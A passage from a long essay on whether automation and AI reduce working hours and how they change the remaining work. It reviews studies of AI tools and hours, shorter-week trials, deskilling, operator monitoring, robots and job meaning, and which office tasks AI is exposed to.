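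Pensions offer a rough check on the role of T. The Americans whose leisure grew most were those over 65, the group that gained a large income not tied to work. But they were often in worse health than younger workers, and many pensions required them to stop work, so the comparison can't show how a younger person would respond. The discussion of the income premise considers who might receive such an income from AI.

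### Why nobody works fifteen hours

The model allows hours to stay constant, but it doesn't explain why people still find so much to spend their money on. According to Econlib, when a machine makes one thing cheap, people start to want others that they couldn't afford before or hadn't thought of. Ramey adds that medical technology may have made income more valuable by offering extra years of life. This explanation seems right but incomplete. A person content with what the average American worker produced in 1930 could have earned it in under nine hours a week by 2005, though only by giving up later goods such as antibiotics. But new goods don't explain the gap in working hours between countries, since Germans can buy them too.

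Keynes himself worried about competition for rank, and Ramey's best evidence of it concerns unpaid time. She and Garey Ramey found that American parents, especially those with degrees, spent much more time on their children from the 1990s on. They attribute part of the increase to competition for places at prestigious colleges, which leads parents to tutor their children and sign them up for after-school activities that look good on an application. Parents with degrees showed no similar increase in Canada, where the university hierarchy is less steep. If families will give up their evenings for this, they may well also work longer to pay for a house near a good school. Among other things, the model leaves out this kind of competition, in which a parent who works an hour less might fall behind, though none would if every parent did the same.

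Others blame how owners and employers divide the gains. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off have taken most of the gains in productivity since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. The timing fits the American figures reasonably well. But low pay alone doesn't explain long hours. In the model, a worker whose wage stagnates and one whose wage rises eightfold both work 40 hours. Unequal shares would matter more if the gains went to shareholders rather than ordinary workers, or if employers refused to offer shorter weeks. Many jobs have fixed hours, and a worker who would take a fifth less pay for a fifth fewer hours often can't find an employer who will agree.

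Finally, work may have become more pleasant. Ramey and Francis suspect that an office worker today enjoys the job more than a factory worker did in 1900. In a 1985 survey, Americans rated their paid work 7 out of 10 for enjoyment, below television at 7.8 but well above laundry at 4.8. If the burden of every hour in the model were halved, the worker would choose almost 57 hours instead of 40. More pleasant work could therefore cancel the fall in hours that higher income would otherwise bring, hiding a real preference for leisure. It is less clear whether work has become more pleasant overall. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl estimate that shifts between occupations since 1950 made work less tiring and painful for both sexes and happier for women, but more stressful and less happy for men. Their method misses improvements within an occupation.

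These explanations are compatible. New wants, and perhaps pleasanter jobs, help explain why no rich country has come near a fifteen-hour week. The European gap supports explanations involving taxes, unions and employers, which could most easily turn out differently with AI.

### AI at a technology company

From April to December 2025, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees, who had broad access to generative AI. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed work on site two days a week and held about 40 interviews with people in several departments, including engineering and design.

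In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described three ways work had become more intense. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to the AI over lunch, before meetings or in the evening, so work filled what had been pauses. And they ran several jobs at once, with AI working in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

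Often nobody had asked them to do any of this. They enjoyed the momentum while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. The programmer Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, recognised the pattern. He finds he can get a lot done on two or three projects in parallel, but an hour or two of this uses up nearly all his mental energy for the day.

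Ye thinks the extra effort can become compulsory, because workers who do more out of excitement raise what colleagues and managers expect of them. Housewives faced something similar when new machines raised the standard of cleanliness, but an employer can dismiss a worker who falls short.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change was due to AI. The 200-person company may have been growing or facing a deadline, and its engineers might have worked longer days anyway. Staff at a technology company are also more likely than most people to find experimenting with AI exciting. Watching people work for eight months is a good way to learn how saved time gets filled, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens.

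Ye and Ranganathan recommend that companies adopt an "AI practice", with pauses before major decisions, protected time to concentrate and time to talk with colleagues. These measures might make the work more sustainable, but they would not shorten the working day.

### Studies with comparison groups

Results from larger studies are less dramatic. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in eleven occupations that AI chatbots could readily help with, such as accounting, teaching and software development. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

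After two years, chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or recorded hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent, which is about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large productivity gains.

The survey also asked users what they did with the time they saved, and allowed more than one answer. About 85 per cent moved it to other tasks, about 30 per cent spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of the technology, mostly in dealing with pupils who had used one.

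*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. The researchers randomly chose who would receive Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, and tracked what people did in Microsoft's software. Random assignment makes this the strongest design of the group, though most of the researchers work for Microsoft. In the latest version of the results, workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the six-month trial. They also worked less outside their regular hours. The number and mix of their tasks did not detectably change.

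An earlier version of the paper suggests why the savings went no further. Time spent on email fell at once because people can deal with their own inboxes as they like, but time in meetings, which nobody can shorten alone, didn't change. Dillon and colleagues recorded activity only in particular programs, so they can't say where all the saved time went. But the drop in out-of-hours work suggests that some of it became free time, the opposite of what Ye saw.

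Workers in South Korea also seem to have kept some of the time they saved. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 of them for the Bank of Korea in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week estimated that it cut their working time by 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. People who saved more time did not produce more, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as leisure on the job. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the share of working time that users spent on such leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour a week. This leisure made the day easier, but workers could not use it for anything that required leaving work, such as collecting a child from school.

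Only Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, report a large increase in hours. They used the American government's time diaries to compare occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much AI could help with their tasks, whether or not anyone used it. Between 2022 and 2023, weekly work rose by 3.75 hours in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI relative to those at the 25th, and leisure fell by a similar amount. In their longer-run data, which start in 2004, the lost leisure was mostly socialising, relaxing and travel, and screen time hardly changed.

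An effect of 3.75 hours a week in the first year of ChatGPT is hard to believe. If a third of the people in the more exposed occupations used generative AI that year, and nobody in the less exposed ones did, each user would have had to add about eleven hours a week. It seems more likely that something else was changing in office jobs as the pandemic receded. Over 2004 to 2023 as a whole, Jiang and colleagues find a smaller association with AI in general, of about 2.25 hours a week, or half that when they allow for permanent differences between occupations.

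The evidence on why hours might rise is more useful than the headline figure. Hours rose more where a few employers dominated local hiring, and where firms faced strong competition and had to pass their gains on to customers. They also rose more after 2020 in jobs that people could do from home and that AI could monitor closely. These patterns fit Marx's view that whoever controls the machine decides what happens to the saved hours.

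The Danish and American results conflict less if diaries capture unpaid evening work at home that official records miss, but the Copilot experiment found less evening work. On balance, AI tools had saved office workers an hour or two a week by 2025, and most of that time went into other work. There is little sign of a shorter working week and no good evidence of a much longer one. The tools have become far more capable since then, so these amounts may be out of date, but better tools don't change who decides how the saved time is used.

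### Fixing the shorter week first

In these workplaces, people saved time first and then other things filled it. In trials of shorter weeks, employers cut hours first and staff then have to find the savings. In the second half of 2022, 61 British organisations with about 2,900 staff cut working time for six months without cutting pay, many of them by closing or releasing staff for one day a week. Average hours fell from 38 to 34 a week, which was less than a full day but far more free time than any of the AI studies found. When the trial ended, 56 of the organisations kept the arrangement.

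Employers in trials of a shorter week had to decide in advance what to stop doing. The sociologists Wen Fan and Juliet Schor and their colleagues studied 141 organisations in six countries, which typically spent about two months beforehand reorganising work and dropping unnecessary meetings. Individual Copilot users could not make this kind of coordinated change. Staff burnout fell and job satisfaction rose, with no similar improvement at twelve companies that kept their normal hours. All the organisations had volunteered, which firms that expect a shorter week to fail don't do, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if a government required one everywhere.

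In trials between 2015 and 2019, the city of Reykjavík and Iceland's national government moved more than 2,500 public employees from a 40-hour week to 35 or 36 hours on the same pay. Unions then negotiated shorter hours, or the right to ask for them, for most of the country's workforce. Those agreements covered whole groups of employers, so a firm did not have to shorten its week alone.

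## What automation does to the jobs that remain

A machine may change someone's job a great deal without changing their hours. In *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*, the philosopher John Danaher doubts that AI will cause mass redundancies. He expects it to remove the parts of jobs that give people purpose and satisfaction, so people will keep working but in worse jobs. If he is right, the task premise fails even for people whose income is safe, because the work that machines leave them is duller than what they did before.

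This complaint is much older than AI. In *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, the economist Robert Shiller (2019) finds that for two centuries people have feared a demeaning next job almost as much as unemployment. He quotes a farmer who wrote to a Connecticut newspaper in 1785 that he had once thought of selling his farm to escape the repetition. But the farmer had come to love his independence, and his heart swelled when his wife praised his straight furrows. Shiller doubts that he would have entirely welcomed a machine that did the ploughing. Shiller thinks the same feeling of loss can arise without machines, as when chain stores introduce standard procedures.

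### Eighteen steps to make a pin

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop in which ten men shared about eighteen operations. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and others sharpened the point or fitted the head. Together they made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, while an untrained man working alone might not have made twenty. Later in the book, Smith warned that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no occasion to use his mind and generally becomes "stupid and ignorant".

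In 1832 Charles Babbage, who designed early computing machines, pointed out that employers have a second reason to split up a craft. Suppose a craftsman earns $40 an hour and works eight hours, but only two of those hours need his full skill. The employer pays $320 for the day. If the employer hires him for only the two skilled hours and pays someone else $15 an hour for the other six, the same work costs $170, even if no machine is used and nobody works faster.

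Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers take over the planning of work and leave workers to carry out instructions. Each worker then needs less training, costs less and is easier to replace. Sociologists call this deskilling, and Braverman thought it was happening to clerks as well as machinists.

Splitting a craft into separate tasks also makes it easier to mechanize. In an 1890 textbook that Shiller quotes, the economist Alfred Marshall stated as a general rule that machines will sooner or later take over any manufacturing operation that people can reduce to uniformity. Defenders of the liberation argument can therefore reply to Braverman that machines eventually remove the dull tasks that the splitting created. But until then, people do the tasks that are still too awkward or expensive to automate,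 and they may do them for their whole working lives.

Marshall was not very worried, because he expected machinery to make businesses larger and more complex and so create more demanding jobs, especially in management. He also thought monotonous work was a serious evil only when it made the rest of life monotonous, and he believed factory workers had lively enough company to prevent that. He may have been right about the number of interesting jobs in the economy, but a coppersmith who loses his craft does not necessarily get one of them.

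Anyone who starts from the example of the excavator will tend to overlook deskilling. Digging by hand was never a craft that anyone could split into eighteen separate tasks, and the excavator driver had to learn more than the labourer with the shovel.

### Keeping up with the machine

Marx thought factory machinery could make work worse even while making it lighter. He wrote in *Capital* that workers use hand tools, but in a factory the machine uses the worker. Even lighter work could become a kind of torture, because the machine "deprives the work of all interest".

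Speed is a large part of how automation changes the jobs that remain. An expensive machine earns nothing while idle, so its owner wants it to run without a break. If each worker on a line has forty seconds before the next item arrives, they can't change the order of their tasks, slow down after lunch or stop to help a colleague. A washing machine at home doesn't put this pressure on anyone, because the laundry can sit in the drum until somebody is ready to hang it up.

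### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Automation can also leave people with too little to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to operators in process plants and on flight decks. Engineers consider the operator unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. The operator gets the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

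Taking over from an automated system is harder than it looks, because the operator has stopped practising. An experienced operator changes the output of a process smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Operators who control a plant by hand also keep track of its current state, and some arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn it. An operator who has only been watching lacks that knowledge when the alarm sounds, and by then the plant is already behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual to control.

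Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a firm installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and takes more factors into account than people can, a person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly.

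Bainbridge calls the resulting job one of the worst types, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or keep up the skills needed for that responsibility. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. That operators chose to do work a machine could do for them is some evidence against the liberation argument, though it comes from only one plant. She suggests, among other remedies, letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator. She adds that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

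### Robots in fourteen European industries

Large surveys can test whether such effects are common. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) combined the European Working Conditions Surveys of 2010, 2015 and 2021 with counts of industrial robots from 2005 to 2020. Their data cover 14 industries in 20 countries, with about 26,000 workers in the main comparison. They measured robot adoption as the number of robots an industry added over four years per 10,000 workers.

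Robots could be blamed for harm that something else caused. Suppose Italian food factories buy robots in the same years that their managers start treating staff worse. Workers' answers would then decline as the robots arrived, even if the robots did no harm. To deal with this, Nikolova and her co-authors used an instrumental variable, much as Gihleb and colleagues did in their study of injuries. They predicted how many robots an industry in one country would add from how many the same industry added in all the other countries, then tested whether workers' answers changed with the predicted number. Bad managers in Italy don't influence what Swedish food factories buy, so they should not distort the prediction.

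| Quality of work | What it covers | Change when robot adoption doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningfulness | The feeling of doing useful work, and of work well done | −0.9% |
| Autonomy | Choosing the order, method and speed of tasks | −1.0% |
| Competence | Having the right skills, solving problems, learning new things | −0.6% |
| Relations at work | Help and support from colleagues and managers | −0.3% |

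The last two results are less reliable, because they weaken or disappear in some of the checks that Nikolova and colleagues ran.

A fall of 0.9 per cent is small. The researchers put meaningfulness on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the fall is less than half a point. If a hundred workers were ranked by how meaningful they found their jobs, a fall of this size would move the one in the middle back about two places.

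*Robots make your work less meaningful*, the three researchers' summary of their results for Brookings, makes the effect sound larger than their equation implies. They calculate that if the food industry, with 74 robots per 10,000 workers, caught up with the car industry, with 629, meaningfulness would fall by a "staggering" 6.8 per cent. They get this figure by multiplying 0.9 per cent by the 7.5-fold increase. But their equation uses a measure close to a logarithm, in which every doubling has about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes roughly three doublings, which gives a fall of 2 to 3 per cent. The comparison also applies an estimate about newly added robots to the total number of robots.

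A more basic reason for caution is that the main equation doesn't allow for lasting differences between industries, though it does allow for differences between countries and survey years, and for each worker's occupation and education. Part of the result therefore comes from comparing car workers with people in education and research, who have almost no robots around them and may find their work meaningful for other reasons. Using robot purchases in other countries doesn't solve this, because car makers buy many robots everywhere. Average meaningfulness within each industry stayed fairly steady between the surveys, while robots became several times more common.

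The results on autonomy fit the older theories better. Autonomy fell mainly among people whose jobs involve repetitive hand or arm movements. Robots did not reduce autonomy among people who worked with computers, many of whom probably programmed or supervised the machines. In the 2021 survey the effect turned positive. Workers may have adapted by then, or the pandemic may have distorted the sample, since interviewers worked by telephone and reached far more graduates than before. The data don't show which workers were near a robot, and they leave out anyone who had lost a job to one.

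### Jobs that got better

Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020), in *Robots in the Workplace*, argue that robots can make work more or less meaningful because they can strengthen or weaken each of five aspects of meaningful work: pursuing a purpose, social relationships, using and developing skills, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. For example, a robot that takes over the repetitive part of a job may leave the worker more time for the job's purpose, while a workplace with fewer human colleagues may be lonelier.

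A drug-dispensing robot had several of these effects at once in a hospital pharmacy. Nikolova and colleagues retell the case from a 2012 study by Barrett and others. The pharmacists received medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, so their work became more interesting and more sociable. Their assistants used to find the medicines on the shelves and bring them over. After the robot arrived, they only loaded it, and it guided them on where to put each item, so their knowledge of the shelves became useless. The technicians had done much the same work as the assistants, but they gained skill and standing because the robot often stalled and only they were allowed to repair it.

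The technicians' improvement depended on a rule that kept assistants from fixing the robot. Some assistants knew how, and the hospital could have let them. The improvement also depended on the robot's faults, and a more reliable model might have left the technicians with the job that Bainbridge describes. Because the robot made work better for some people and worse for others, the average change across the pharmacy could have been close to zero.

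Some surveys find that AI has improved work overall. *Examining the Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Usage on Work Engagement* finds that employees who use AI more are more engaged, partly because they feel less alienated from their work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* links AI use to feeling better at work. Both results are evidence against Danaher's prediction, but perhaps weak evidence, because people who already like their jobs may be quicker to try new tools.

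Easy tasks that look like drudgery on their own can also give workers a rest, which they lose when the tasks are automated. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe research by Waardenburg on customer service staff whose employer automated simple enquiries. The staff spent more of the day giving emotional support, which they found more meaningful, but they missed the simple enquiries, which had let them take a breather between difficult ones. For the change to be a clear gain, the employer would have to replace those breathers with real breaks.

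### Writing less and checking more

Software engineers were among the first office workers to hand much of their writing to AI. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed engineers who used these tools, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. The results so far fit the task premise: by the second survey, 82 per cent of respondents said they spent less time writing code, and they described most of what they no longer wrote as routine, such as small functions and boilerplate, the standard code that programs repeat with minor changes.

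Vella and Blincoe also found that work had shifted from creating code towards testing and reviewing it. They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. Engineers spent barely more time reviewing code than before, so checking took up a larger share of their work mainly because they spent less time writing it. They consistently thought they were more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially the mental effort it took and their ability to concentrate without interruption. The engineers were volunteers, many from New Zealand, and all the measures are based on their own impressions.

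AI agents, the next generation of tools, can carry out whole tasks and leave the developer to approve the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval (2026)* reports that 49 of 198 developers enjoyed coding more with agents but got less satisfaction from their work. Someone can enjoy watching a program come together quickly and still take less pride in it afterwards. Developers who found supervision more demanding tended to be less satisfied and more worried about their prospects, but they reported about the same enjoyment as other developers.

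Experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control (2025)* were much happier. On average, they rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at 5.11 out of 6, and some said that coding had become fun again. They also kept control of the work, treating the agents' suggestions as inspiration and doing the thinking themselves. This resembles the European finding that robots did not reduce the autonomy of people who worked with computers, and people seem to mind automation less when they direct the machine.

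Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to this kind of checking. A plant operator has to act within minutes or seconds, while a developer can usually take time to read code. A reviewer also stays alert when an AI makes frequent mistakes, while an operator has trouble staying alert at a plant that seldom fails. That advantage shrinks as the AI improves, because a reviewer who has approved two hundred correct drafts will probably read the next one less closely. The loss of skill seems more serious. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later operators could not be expected to have. Today's reviewers likewise learned to judge code by writing it.

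### Going back to working alone

In a paper in *Scientific Reports*, Suqing Wu and four co-authors tested how using AI for one task affects people's motivation when they do the next without it. According to Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, a news report in Fortune, they ran four experiments in which 3,500 participants did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others did both without help. People who went from ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11 per cent drop in intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake, and a 20 per cent rise in boredom. The researchers think people lose their connection to what they produce when they don't feel fully in charge of it.

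The result fits Danaher's prediction, but the boredom may be temporary, just as walking can feel tedious for a while after a car ride. The experiments used short, assigned tasks, so they can't show whether the boredom would fade over weeks in a real job.

How people use the AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In another *Scientific Reports* study, Lee, Yin and Jia gave 269 people writing tasks from their own occupations. One group worked without AI, another copied what the AI wrote, and a third wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. People who copied felt less confident that they could do such work unaided, felt less ownership of the result and found the work less meaningful. Their confidence and sense of meaning stayed lower when they went back to working without AI. Those who drafted first did about as well on these measures as people who had no AI.

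Copying was also more enjoyable and satisfying at first, but that advantage reversed once people had to work alone again. A manager who asked staff how they liked a new tool in its first week could easily miss the harm. Surveys that find AI users happier could also miss it if they ask only about work done with AI.

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) tested where in the process people need to be involved. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without help one day and another with ChatGPT the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with ChatGPT. In the first, the AI supplied the idea, outline and text, and the student could only approve or reject them. In the second, the student devised the idea and outline, and the AI wrote the story. In the third, the student and the AI worked together throughout.

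Students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than the others and expressed less pride in their stories. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". Readers also rated their stories lower than those that students and the AI had written together, after allowing for how well each student wrote unaided. The other two arrangements produced similar levels of pride, so contributing something of their own seems to matter more to people than when they contribute it. The contrast was unusually sharp because the experiment barred the approve-or-reject group from offering any ideas, which few employers would do. The groups also did not clearly differ in how one measure, the freedom the process allowed, changed from the first day to the second.

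Automation may also change how people feel about their pay. In *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?*, participants who wrote advertising copy with AI felt they had made less effort and had earned the money less, although the researchers detected no change in how the participants spent it.

In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, all three arrangements took about the same time, so an employer would have saved no money by choosing the one that people liked least. But the experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. With a model that produces a good draft in seconds, having a person outline first slows the work down. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to persist as models improve, because people want to use their own judgement. If they are right, better AI will widen the cost gap between the arrangement workers prefer and the cheapest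 one, and Braverman would have expected most employers to choose the cheapest.

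## Which office tasks AI takes over, and which ones workers want to lose

On 29 March 2024, the fantasy and science-fiction writer Joanna Maciejewska complained on X (WIST, 2026) that companies were pushing AI in the wrong direction. Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art* reports that the post drew nearly 3 million views in less than a week. "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes", she wrote, so that she could make art and write. As she saw it, AI was taking the art and writing and leaving her the chores. If she was right, the task premise is false for AI.

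She added the next day that she didn't want an actual laundry robot. She wanted AI to concentrate on tasks people hate, such as taxes. Preparing a tax return isn't physical work, so her complaint covers office work as well as housework.

aaronmclin (2024), in *Labor Saving*, a blog post, asks why people who do laundry and dishes for a living should lose their jobs to machines sooner than writers. A writer who wants more time could also pay somebody else to do the chores. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that automating housework harms nobody, as the laundresses who lost their customers to the electric washer could have testified. But Maciejewska was talking about her own unpaid chores, and her point about which tasks people enjoy doesn't depend on who else does them for a wage.

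### Why machines learned to write before they could wash up

One person replied to Maciejewska that art and writing had turned out to be much easier for AI than washing dishes. The roboticist Hans Moravec had similarly written in 1988 that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

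Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder to automate than abstract thought. Animals have been seeing and moving for up to a billion years, so human brains do both very well and without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it and find it hard. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Most people can wash a wine glass while thinking about something else, even though they have to find the edge of a wet, transparent object and grip it firmly without breaking it.

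The supply of training examples probably matters too. AI learned to write from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how people fold shirts. According to the Mozilla Foundation, people now earn up to $25 an hour folding laundry with a smartphone strapped to their forehead, so that robots can learn from the footage.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, with a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines. His examples fall into four groups:

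| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs |

AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, which are boring, or hard for both, which seem hopeless. They focus on tasks like football, which is easy for people but hard for machines, and web search, which is the opposite. Looking only at these two groups makes it seem that whatever is easy for people must be hard for machines. Narayanan also warns against using this idea, known as Moravec's paradox, to predict that robots will stay clumsy. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of what computers couldn't do until a breakthrough around 2012.

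Narayanan's doubts about reasoning now look less justified. In early 2026 he wrote that AI was still far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research, but according to Borretti, AI was already taking over intellectual work from mathematicians by August. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof. Narayanan suggests that AI improves fastest where it gets quick and accurate feedback.

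If researchers' interests partly explain the paradox, housework may have stayed manual partly because they neglected it. The British Academy's *If robots steal our jobs will they also take out our trash?* illustrates this with a 1957 novel by Robert Heinlein, in which an inventor remarks that "amazingly little real thought had been given to housework". On that view, home robots could improve quickly once companies invest heavily in them.

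### Home robots in late 2026

The 1X NEO, a humanoid home robot, sells for $20,000, but a person wearing a virtual-reality headset operates it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, puts the subscription at $499 a month and mentions worries about privacy. For an hour of work every day, that would be about $16 an hour. NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

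Other companies hire robots out or sell them more cheaply. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Euronews, 2026) describes a cleaning service that costs €26 an hour and has a waiting list. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting humanoids can cope with the clutter that earlier machines could not handle. A customisable robot that learns tasks is on sale for $1,688, though its maker planned to assemble only 100 in its second batch (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*). A firm in Wuhan announced that it would lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households (闫, 2026, *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*). Its promotional video shows one making a bed and cooking tomatoes and eggs, but this is weak evidence of how the robots would perform in those homes.

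Using a robot that somebody operates remotely through a headset is closer to hiring a cleaner than to buying a dishwasher, because the family no longer has to wash the dishes but another person still does.

Office software has advanced much faster. Borretti writes that $20 a month now buys an AI that produces large amounts of mostly working code almost instantly. So Maciejewska's complaint has held up well for housework, but whether it also holds for office work depends on whether AI is taking over the tasks people want to lose.

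### The tasks workers call pointless

Two papers from 2026 address these questions with the same survey: *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* by Davide Ghia and three co-authors, and *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* by Jaspreet Ranjit and three co-authors. Ranjit and Daniele Quercia worked on both papers, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

The researchers recruited 202 American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The workers rated 171 computer-based tasks from 22 occupations. The task descriptions came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each person rated only tasks they knew well, about three on average, which gave 620 ratings.

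Ghia and colleagues measured which tasks workers find pointless with a scale that combines ratings of five statements, such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change", into a single score. Workers' ratings of the five statements were consistent enough with one another to suggest that the statements measure one underlying attitude. Scores varied between tasks within a single job. One nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, and recording patients' information and vital signs as less meaningful.

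The workers also rated how much they would want an AI to do each task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). When the pointlessness score rose by one standard deviation, the desire for automation rose by 0.39 points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). They also thought the more pointless tasks would need less of their own involvement, by about 0.22 points on another five-point scale. For these tasks they preferred an AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and they cared less about whether it could explain itself.

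This supports part of the liberation argument, since people are readier to give up tasks they don't value, but the relationship is moderate. Two ratings that are two standard deviations apart in pointlessness, a large gap, would differ by about 0.8 points in the desire for automation, which is less than the step from "moderately" to "a lot".

The researchers' statistical model treats each task as a fixed effect, which normally means that every task gets its own baseline. If so, the 0.39 comes from comparing people who disagree about the same task. For example, a loan officer who finds processing applications pointless is keener to hand it over than one who doesn't, perhaps because the first is fed up with the whole job. The figure would then be better evidence of which workers welcome automation than of which tasks workers in general would give up.

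Tasks with high scores included processing loan applications and drafting and reviewing legal documents. Borrowers need their loans, so these tasks are better examples of drudgery than of pointless work. Ghia and colleagues accept that a task can feel disconnected from any result and still serve an important function. They recommend that firms give such tasks to AI if it can do them reliably, rather than abolish them.

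### The tasks most exposed to AI

Ranjit and colleagues asked which tasks have high AI exposure, meaning that current or near-term AI could do them or greatly speed them up. Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the method. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and others asked whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes. According to Ranjit and colleagues, Eloundou's team estimated that language models alone met this test for most tasks in only 1.8 per cent of American occupations, but that the share rose to over 46 per cent when software built around the models was included.

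Ranjit and colleagues used an index that matches AI patents to task descriptions, and counted tasks scoring in the top quarter as exposed to AI. They compared 3,179 exposed computer tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones on 33 statements about meaning, wellbeing and status. They ignored differences smaller than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

Seven differences between exposed and less exposed tasks passed the test. Tasks exposed to AI scored higher for needing new ideas, making people happy and giving them freedom in how to do the work. Less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. Exposed tasks include an art director's first page layout and an actuary's table of the probability of natural disasters. Counselling a student whose academic and personal problems are connected is less exposed.

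The 33 statements included the five about pointlessness, and none of those five was among the seven differences. By this index, AI isn't aimed particularly at pointless tasks or away from them. That counts against a strong form of the task premise, in which AI takes over busywork first.

The tasks exposed to AI involve a lot of creativity and freedom in the arts, engineering and science, but much less in office support. An art director who says AI takes the best part of the job and a filing clerk who says it takes the worst could therefore both be right.

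These results are less secure than the number of tasks suggests. People rated only 171 tasks, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated all 10,131 in the full set by answering as a worker in each occupation. Its ratings differed from people's by 1.1 points on average, while people differed from one another by about 1.0, so it predicted a worker's rating nearly as well as another worker's rating would. But its ratings don't come from experience of doing the jobs, and Ranjit and colleagues found them more uniform and optimistic than people's in some sectors.

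When the researchers repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, every difference except the one in creativity held up, six of the seven in all. Workers' own ratings therefore give some support to the claim that AI threatens happy and self-directed tasks, but the evidence about creative tasks comes from a language model's ratings. The human sample is also limited because the researchers favoured exposed tasks when choosing what to ask workers about, which probably left fewer unexposed tasks for comparison.

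Patents are also an imperfect guide to which tasks AI takes over. A patent shows what a company hoped to protect, and many never lead to a product that anyone uses. A chatbot can help with thousands of tasks that no patent describes.

### How both results can be true

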